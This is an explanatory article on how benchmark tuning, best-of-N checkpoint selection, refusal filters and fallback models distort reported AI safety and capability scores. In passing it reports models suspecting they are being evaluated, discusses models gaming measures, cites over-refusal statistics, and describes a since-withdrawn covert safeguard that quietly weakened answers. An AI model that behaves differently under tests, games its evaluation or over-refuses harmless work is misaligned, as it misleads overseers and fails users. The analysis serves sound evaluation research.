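# How tuning to tests and heavy refusal filtering distort the measured safety and usefulness of AI models

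## What safety scores and usefulness scores measure

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text in answer to a request. Companies that release these models publish test results with them. Capability scores measure skills, such as the share of mathematics problems or programming tasks a model gets right. Safety scores measure how often it gives help it should withhold, and usefulness scores fall when it refuses harmless requests. Policymakers treat these results as a sign of what the technology can do, and researchers use them to find gaps worth working on.

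Two practices distort safety and usefulness scores. Developers can tune a model to the tests, so that its score rises more than the quality it is meant to measure. They can also add filters that refuse or divert so many requests that the system looks safer, or less useful, than the underlying model.

### From pretrained model to deployed system

There are several layers between a chatbot's user and the model itself, and a published score may refer to any of them.

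Developers start with a pretrained model, a very large set of numbers called weights that they adjust using a vast amount of text until the model predicts well what comes next. The training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which the developer reports its tests at release. A pretrained model will continue almost any passage and has no settled habit of helping or refusing.

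Those habits come from later training, or post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gives more of the kind they prefer. The developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and results from testing an early checkpoint may not apply to the version it releases. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses in some tests of dangerous abilities.

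The remaining layers do not change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's input. Programmers who connect their own software to the model through its API may send no system prompt. Another layer is the safety filter, or classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these filters as smaller automated AI systems that detect requests in a guarded subject, or harmful output, and intervene. Such a filter typically gives each request a suspicion score and blocks those that score above a chosen threshold.

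Instead of refusing a blocked request, some systems use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model and gives the user that model's answer. Fable 5.2 (November 2026) sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

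The deployed system includes the model, instructions, filters and fallback. Its name may not show what it contains. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A statement about "the model" could therefore be true of only one of them.

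### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a tester knows which requests are harmful and which are harmless. Each request then has four possible outcomes, two of them errors.

| | The system answers | The system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Error: harmful compliance | Correct refusal |
| Harmless request | Correct help | Error: over-refusal |

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests in the test that the system answers when it should not. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system declines. The two rates cover different requests, so neither can be calculated from the other.

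An invented test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests makes this concrete.

| Invented system | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Careful | 30 | 80 | 3% | 8% |
| Erratic | 450 | 500 | 45% | 50% |

The system that refuses everything has a perfect safety score, but nobody would have a reason to use it. A developer who published only the harmful compliance rate could not show that its own system was any better. The overall refusal rate is also inadequate because it combines refusals of harmful and harmless requests. The careful system refuses 970 harmful and 80 harmless requests, while the erratic one refuses 550 and 500. Both therefore refuse 1,050 requests, or 52.5%, even though the careful system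 distinguishes harmful from harmless requests well and the erratic one does little better than chance.

Like the erratic model, a real model can refuse many harmless requests and still comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) did each. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one test set and produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, effectively zero.

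It would be a mistake to conclude that developers face no trade-off. The models in that comparison differ in how well they tell harm from harmlessness, and such differences can hide a trade-off that each developer meets when adjusting its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains a case. In tests of the model as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models compared, and refused malicious requests at the lowest. (A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.)

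The two-by-two table also doesn't show that a reply can engage with a harmful request without doing harm, for instance by explaining a danger. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore sort replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They used two other language models as judges to classify the replies. The over-refusal figures hardly depended on the choice of judge, but the harmful compliance figures varied substantially.

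Strictness of grading matters as much for Anthropic's own numbers. On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of harmful requests. Much of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of the replies it marked down discouraged drug use. When the same weights were run with the consumer product's system prompt, the harmful response rate fell by a factor of about eleven, to 0.47%, and over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%.

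### What a benchmark is evidence of

Most safety and usefulness scores come from benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. In a safety benchmark, the task might be to respond to a list of dangerous requests, the metric might be the share of responses that give no harmful help, and the phenomenon might be "harmlessness".

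Only the first two can be observed. The phenomenon has to be inferred from them, and the soundness of that inference is called construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that AI researchers mostly skip this inference and report a result on a set of mathematics problems as though it were mathematical ability.

The questions in a benchmark are a small sample of those its makers could have asked, and a score is good evidence only about questions of the same sort. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose questions keep the arithmetic easy because candidates can't use calculators. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how well it does on the same kind of problem with large numbers, where language models struggle.

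Benchmark makers often don't show that their tests measure what they claim to measure, a property called construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition, and the review includes harmlessness among its examples. Two safety scores can therefore differ because the benchmark makers disagree about what counts as harm.

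Even a benchmark with broad content is finite and made for a particular setting, so breadth does not solve the problem. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks for "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world but has to put most of it behind a door marked "Everything Else". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that are easy to check, whereas workplace tasks overlap, involve other people, and may end without agreement on whether they were done well.

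### Goodhart's law

A benchmark is already an imperfect sample, and the problem gets worse when people aim for a high score. They have good reason to do so. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark helped dry up funding for AI research, and how a single strong result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, set off the field's revival in 2012.

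In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this version to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularized. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

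The regressional kind arises because a test score is part ability and part luck, so choosing the highest score selects for both. If ten checkpoints would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and each takes a test of 100 questions, luck alone will typically move each score by four or five points in either direction (the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 points). If their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. A developer can truthfully publish that figure as the test result, but the chosen checkpoint will fall back to about 70% on new questions. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the test is can lower the winning score to correct for it.

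Training can also break the link between the test and the aim, which is more serious. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal kind of break with answer length. Suppose informative answers tend to be both good and long. An automatic grader may then learn to reward length, and a model trained against this grader will write longer answers that are no better. The safety equivalent would be a model that learns to refuse whenever an alarming word appears. Its harmful compliance rate would fall on a test full of alarming words, even though it had learned nothing about harm. In the related extremal kind, a measure may track the aim well over the ordinary range of behaviour but stop tracking it once training pushes the model outside that range.

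Retesting a model on new questions reveals whether its score was high by chance. It may not reveal whether the score still tracks safety or usefulness, because a shortcut that works on the old questions also works on new ones in the same style. To check that, the tester has to use a different kind of question.

In the adversarial kind of distortion, the model itself games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged that the models of 2022 could not do this, but that judgement is now dated. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Such suspicion does not show that the models manipulate their results, but a model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently under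 it.

A measure can still be useful after somebody optimises it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms that goal. It proves that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The strong form is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly so, because hard optimisation tends to find those rare cases.

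### Tuning and filtering

Evaluation-targeted tuning is training, adjusting or selecting a model to raise its score on a particular test. It can lead developers to select a model that scored well by chance, or raise the score without improving what the test is meant to measure. It can also lead to contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which lets a model score well by recall.

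Testing a model during development also helps developers find real faults. Before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations about suicide and self-harm. They noticed that the model discouraged self-harm and pointed people to human support, but tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Anthropic added lines to the system prompt that steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, and reports that this partly fixed the problem. The change helps users, but once a developer has changed a system in response to a test, that test is a weaker check on whether the change works elsewhere. The developer then needs a held-out test, one that played no part in the repair.

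Filtering distorts safety and usefulness scores without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that dangerous work is hard to tell from medicine. (Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.) A safety test of the deployed system would have found very little harmful compliance in biology because of the filter, and the result would not have shown what the model would do for someone who got past it. A usefulness test would have underrated Fable by counting a weaker model's answers as its own. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and cut fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests by about 85% in its own testing. This made the product much more useful to students and patients,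 although the model was the same.

The over-refusal rate of 0.34% for Fable 5.1 comes from runs without the production filters, so it does not count harmless questions that the filters stop. Outside testers have the opposite problem, because they usually cannot switch the filters off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, an older model. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score recorded for Fable 5 was partly, perhaps almost entirely, the result of Opus 4.8's work.

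## Fixing which system is tested

On the programming test ProgramBench, Fable 5's filters sent every task to another model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi lists scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without those filters, and 79% to 88% for the older Opus 4.8. There are therefore three different answers to how well "the model" does on ProgramBench, depending on which system is tested.

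| System tested | Score on ProgramBench | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model (Mythos 5) | 84–93% | What can the model do when nothing blocks it? |
| Fable 5 with filters, every diverted task counted as a failure | 0% (inferred) | How much of that ability can a user get from this model? |
| Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 | roughly 79–88% (inferred) | How well does the product do the user's task? |

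An evaluator has to choose which system to test before running anything. Someone who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after defeating the filters, needs to test the bare model. A customer deciding whether to pay for Fable needs to test the product. A test of harmful compliance in the product also has to include the fallback model, Opus 4.8, because it has separate safeguards and may answer a harmful request that Fable's filter blocks.

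A developer, unlike most outside testers, can test any of these systems. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that it chose between the two configurations case by case and noted each choice. Keeping track of the configurations is hard, though, and two days after publication Anthropic had to correct the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card.

### How Fable 5 handled a flagged request

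Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of advanced AI. Flagged requests were handled differently depending on how they had arrived.

Anthropic's own apps switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically. One of these apps was Claude Code, a programming tool that some evaluators used to run their tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

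Through the API, which most evaluators used, the same flag produced a refusal and no answer, unless the evaluator had switched fallback on. This refusal was also easy to miss. Anthropic's instructions for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, explain that a refusal comes back as a normal response, not an error, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Testing software that ignores this field will find no answer and mark the task wrong. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its widely used testing program Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure.

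Long tasks make it even harder to tell which model did the work. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless instruction can lead to a refusal several steps later. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Before these later refusals, the model had run a median of four commands, and in 40% of cases it had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in single cells.

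After a switch, the weaker model may handle the rest of the task. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. On the API, later turns keep going to the fallback model for about an hour if fallback is still on. No filter blocked these later turns, so they don't carry the usual switch marker, and a tester who counts only the markers will undercount Opus's share of the work.

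The system being tested can also depend on how the API delivers the answer. If a filter stops an answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text written so far when the API streams the answer, but starts over when the API sends it all at once. Two laboratories could therefore name the same pair of models in their reports and still have tested slightly different systems.

### What four evaluators did

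Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested Fable 5 before its release with fallback on and counted every answer, whichever model wrote it. Fable 5 ranked first, with a blended score of 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. The company recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, while Anthropic had put it at fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary conversations do.

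On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the blended score was 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's score of just under 46%. The fallback rate was 9%. Artificial Analysis did not publish a score with the diverted questions marked wrong, but it can be roughly estimated. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted questions as on the whole exam, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5's own correct answers would then come to about 49%, and its lead would shrink by more than half.

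Vals AI tests models on professional and academic tasks. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model often refused requests through the API, so Vals AI ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The four tests most affected were Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Vals AI also produced scores that counted each refusal as a failure. The two sets of scores differ greatly on some tests and hardly at all on others.

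Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks from many industries, ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code and separated the tasks it finished alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks in which Opus 4.8 took part. Across all tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

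These numbers are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If 35% were diverted, the combined score should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A combined score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. Perhaps the 35% counts something else, or the pass rates cover different sets of tasks. Readers can't tell which without the number of tasks behind each percentage.

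The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of a safety rule unrelated to refusals. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider whose models it tests, to guard against contamination. The foundation offered to post results if it could test the model without handing over its questions.

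### Three ways to score a refusal

An evaluator can count the fallback model's answer, count the refusal as a failure, or leave the task out. This choice can affect the score more than any difference between leading models.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the clearest case from Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 ranked second on Vals AI's list with a score of 93.18% when fallback was used, but dropped to 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

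The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how often the filters intervened. The gap is 37.62 percentage points, which must be the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal. Opus 4.8 presumably also got some wrong. If it answered 90% of the refused questions correctly, the filters intervened on 37.62 ÷ 0.9, or about 42%, of the test questions.

The 90% is an assumption, but the result does not depend on it much. The diverted share must be between 37.62%, if Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, and 44.44%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56% correctly without help. The filters therefore diverted around two in five questions on a standard science exam.

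Under the same assumption, Fable 5 was about 95% accurate on the questions it answered itself, because it answered about 58% of the test and got 55.56% of the whole test right. The 55.56% score therefore understates how much science the model knows, but it is a good measure of what a programmer with no fallback would have received.

Vals AI's results for the next version, Fable 5.1, allow an exact version of this calculation. The fallback models took part in 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.90% with the fallback models' help and 10.69% with those 195 tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passes.

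| Treatment of the 195 diverted tasks | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the result with fallback | 60 of 262 | 22.90% |
| Count each one as a failure | 28 of 262 | 10.69% |
| Leave them out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% (calculated) |

The highest score is almost four times the lowest, although the model did the same work in all three cases. The 41.8% is the closest measure of Fable 5.1 itself, but it covers only the quarter of the test that the filters let through, and that quarter may be unusually easy. The fallback models passed only 32 of the 195 diverted tasks, or 16%. This could be because they are weaker, but the filters may also have diverted the harder tasks. An evaluator can compare the 41.8% with another model's score only if that model is scored on the same 67 tasks.

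Even a fair comparison on shared tasks can mislead customers who care about refusals. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 scored 92.9 points to Opus 4.8's 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had left out 26 tasks, fewer than 3% of the total, that Fable 5 had refused and Opus 4.8 had finished. Counting those refusals as zeros lowers Fable 5's score to 90.3. Opus 4.8 then comes out ahead if it averaged at least 32 points on the same 26 tasks, which seems likely since it finished them.

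### Why a composite index hides the loss

Under strict scoring, Fable 5 lost 37.62 points on GPQA Diamond, but its score on the Vals Index, Vals AI's overall measure, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A reader who looked only at the index would have concluded that refusals hardly mattered.

Averaging is part of the reason. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, a fall of 37.62 points on one test lowers the total by about 3.8. But the Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points. Counting refusals as failures can't raise the score on any test, so GPQA is either left out of the index or carries at most about 0.6% of the weight (0.22 ÷ 37.62). An index built around office work and programming will show little effect from a filter aimed at biology, however often that filter is triggered.

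The index score of 74.92% is probably more relevant to a law firm than the graduate science score, but a biologist would have learned almost nothing about the product from it. Similarly, Fable 5.1's SRE Bench score fell by more than half under strict scoring, while its Vals Index score fell only from 67.87% to 66.85%. Reports therefore need to give the fallback rate for each test, because an average rate can hide large differences between tests, just as an average score can.

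### The hidden limit on AI research

All these calculations depend on knowing which answers came from the model under test. Anthropic at first planned to withhold that information for one subject.

The original system card for Fable 5 described a safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well without telling the user, rather than refuse them or pass them to another model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it.

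According to the card, Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

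The passage drew an angry response within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the gap between Anthropic and everyone else would grow.

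Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the secrecy would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model, a narrower objection than the others but the one most relevant to measurement.

Anthropic defended both the safeguard and its secrecy. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate protection. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces the post in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, produce very few false positives, and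 be ready sooner.

Anthropic backed down the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives as a result of the change. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The extra false positives may not have lasted. By September 2026, Anthropic counted this filter among those with few false positives, based on its own measurements. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

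Anthropic's argument about probing is reasonable, but it also shows why a hidden safeguard ruins outside measurement. Evaluators learn about a model the same way attackers do, by sending requests and studying the answers, so a safeguard hidden from attackers is also hidden from evaluators.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 AI research tasks, and a hidden safeguard weakens its answers on half of them. If the model passes 60% of the unaffected tasks and 20% of the affected ones, it will score 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%, or 40%. A less capable model with no safeguard could also score 40%. If the interventions were visible, the tester could set the affected tasks aside and recover the 60%. Without that information, the tester can't tell how much of the score reflects the model's ability, how often the safeguard acts, or how much it weakens the answers.

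Anthropic's figure of 0.03% does little to reassure such a tester. At that rate, a general test would be almost unaffected, since a set of 1,000 ordinary questions would contain an affected one less than a third of the time. But the safeguard targeted a particular kind of work, and it could trigger constantly on a test made up of that work. Vals AI now runs such a test, the RSI Index, which consists of five tasks in autonomous research and development on language models. Fable 5.1 scored 35.03% and Opus 5 scored 32.10%. Under the original policy, nobody outside Anthropic could have known how much of that three-point gap was due to the models rather than the safeguard.

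Safety researchers who want to know how close AI systems are to improving themselves are among the people most likely to run such tests. A hidden safeguard would have led them to underestimate the ability that worried Anthropic. The company did disclose in the system card that the safeguard existed, but it did not reveal when the safeguard had acted, which testers need to know for every task.

### Harness, provider and date

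A score also depends on the software around the model. In a test of an agent, a program called a harness or scaffold gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, and controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, argued in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that the scaffold and the API provider affect scores more than any other part of the test setup.

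OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an extreme example. On the day it launched in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which runs all developers' models the same way, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

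The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9% is also a real result, and may better reflect what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. But it would be a mistake to compare the 99.9% with a rival's score from the Standard harness, or to read the two numbers as progress over time.

The choice of app can have a similar effect. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and at 7.9% in ChatGPT. Fable 5.1 scored 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra's score is either double Fable 5.1's or equal to it, depending on the app. The test has only 101 tasks, so the gap between Astra's two scores is eight tasks and could be partly due to luck.

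The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Several companies may host the same open-weight model with different settings, such as a lower limit on answer length, and a tester may not notice. Claude models are closed, but customers can reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as Anthropic. The fallback option in UK AISI's program works only on Anthropic's own API. On the other companies' services, the program prints a warning and ignores the option. A tester who missed the warning would record refusals where a colleague running the same test on Anthropic's API recorded Opus's answers. The filters also differed for a time in August 2026, because Anthropic updated its biology filter on its own platform before the update reached the others.

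Dates matter because a developer can change a system without changing its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and later brought it back with additional safeguards. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, tested both versions. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on diagnosing faults in running software, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on connecting software systems and from 43.6% to 43.3% on a separate test of agents. Mercor attributes the losses to the new safeguards. The pattern supports this, since a general decline in the model would probably have shown up in all three results. A June score for Fable 5 can therefore be badly wrong for the version people used later in the summer, even though it was measured correctly.

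### Reporting the system with the score

Evaluators have become more careful since Fable 5's launch. On the day Fable 5.1 was released, Vals AI published the effect of both scoring methods and the number of diverted tasks for the worst-affected tests. Artificial Analysis labelled Fable 5 "with fallback" in the ranking that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reproduced. UK AISI's program now records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in every task. Evaluators can also set it to report an error when a model refuses, so that the refusal is no longer counted as a wrong answer.

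Evaluators still have no common rule for which score to report first. Vals AI leads with the blended score, and LatchBio recommends turning fallback on so that a refusal doesn't throw away a half-finished task. That advice is sensible for users, but it means an evaluator's headline score combines the performance of two or three models.

Anthropic's simplest fallback setting lets the company choose the fallback model for each type of refusal and change that choice later. Evaluators who want tests that others can repeat should name the fallback models themselves, which the API allows.

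A reader can interpret a score for a system of this kind only if the evaluator states the following facts alongside it:

- The exact version of the model and the date of the test. The version should be one that the public can use, or the evaluator should say that it isn't, since developers sometimes submit special variants for testing, as Meta did with Llama 4.
- Whether the safety filters were on, and whether the developer has changed them since.
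- Whether fallback was on, which models could answer, and who chose them.
- How many tasks ended in refusal and how many involved another model, for each test separately. Tasks that switched models halfway belong in this count.
- How the evaluator scored those tasks. If more than a handful were affected, the score with fallback and the score with refusals counted as failures should both appear.
- The harness, the system prompt, the tools available to the model, the effort setting, and whether the software retried after a refusal.
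- The provider, and whether the test ran through an app or the API.
- The number of tasks and repeated runs, with the margin of error.

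## Checking whether a capability score was raised by tuning or selection

A report can state all of these facts and still give a score that is too high. The developer may have prepared the model for that test, or tested many versions and published the luckiest score.

### Four routes to an inflated score

Contamination lets a model recall an answer it should have worked out. Developers usually search their training data for text that matches test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that this search can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test, which the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls search-time contamination. This can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when it was written.

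A developer can also train a model on many tasks in the same format as the test, such as multiple-choice questions, without using any questions from the test. This doesn't break any rules and may teach a useful skill, but it can raise the model's score on a history test without teaching it any history.

In repeated adjustment, a team runs a capability or safety test, changes how it trains the model, runs the test again, and keeps the changes that raised the score. Although no test question enters the training data, after enough rounds the model fits the quirks of those questions.

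Publishing the best of many versions requires no adjustment at all, only a large number of attempts and silence about the rest.

| Route | Score on new questions | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Falls | The model can recite test questions or their answers |
| Practice on the same form | Holds if the form is the same, falls if the form changes | The model's lead shrinks once its rivals get the same practice |
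| Repeated adjustment | Falls | Later versions gain less on the new questions than on the old ones |
| Publishing the best of many | Falls back towards the average of all the versions | The fall is about as large as the number of versions and the noise in the test predict |

### How much the best of N gains by luck

The size of the selection effect depends on the number of versions tested and the noise in the test. Suppose a developer tests N versions that all have the same true accuracy, *a*. Each version's score is *a* + *sZ*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the test's error and *Z* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the draws are independent, the best score is *a* plus *s* times the largest of the N draws.

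Let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. The chance that all N fall below z is then Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(z)^N. For ten versions, this chance reaches one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, which happens at z = 1.50. The best of ten is therefore as likely as not to be at least 1.5*s* too high. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the largest draw is sometimes very large:

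average of the largest draw = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A computer can evaluate the integral for any N, and the result is 1.54 for ten versions and 2.00 for 27.

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error *s* of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or 2.05 percentage points.

| Versions tested | Average excess, in units of *s* | Average published score (true accuracy 70%) |
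|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6% |

The first few versions matter most. Going from one version to ten adds 3.2 points, while going from ten to fifty adds only 1.5.

These figures overstate the usual effect, because the versions normally answer the same 500 questions. If the questions happen to be easy for this kind of model, every version scores too high, and choosing among them does not add to that error. Selection inflates the score only through errors that differ between versions. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the excess from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the excess for the best of ten versions is 1.6 points instead of 3.2. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to fail the same questions, so a high correlation is likely.

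If the versions also differ in real quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true accuracy varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the winner's lead over the other versions is then real, and the rest disappears on new questions. Choosing the best checkpoint is therefore a reasonable way to build a product, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose it as if it came from an independent test.

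### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model A beats model B at π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B). On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Visitors can ask anything, so the test seems hard to prepare for.

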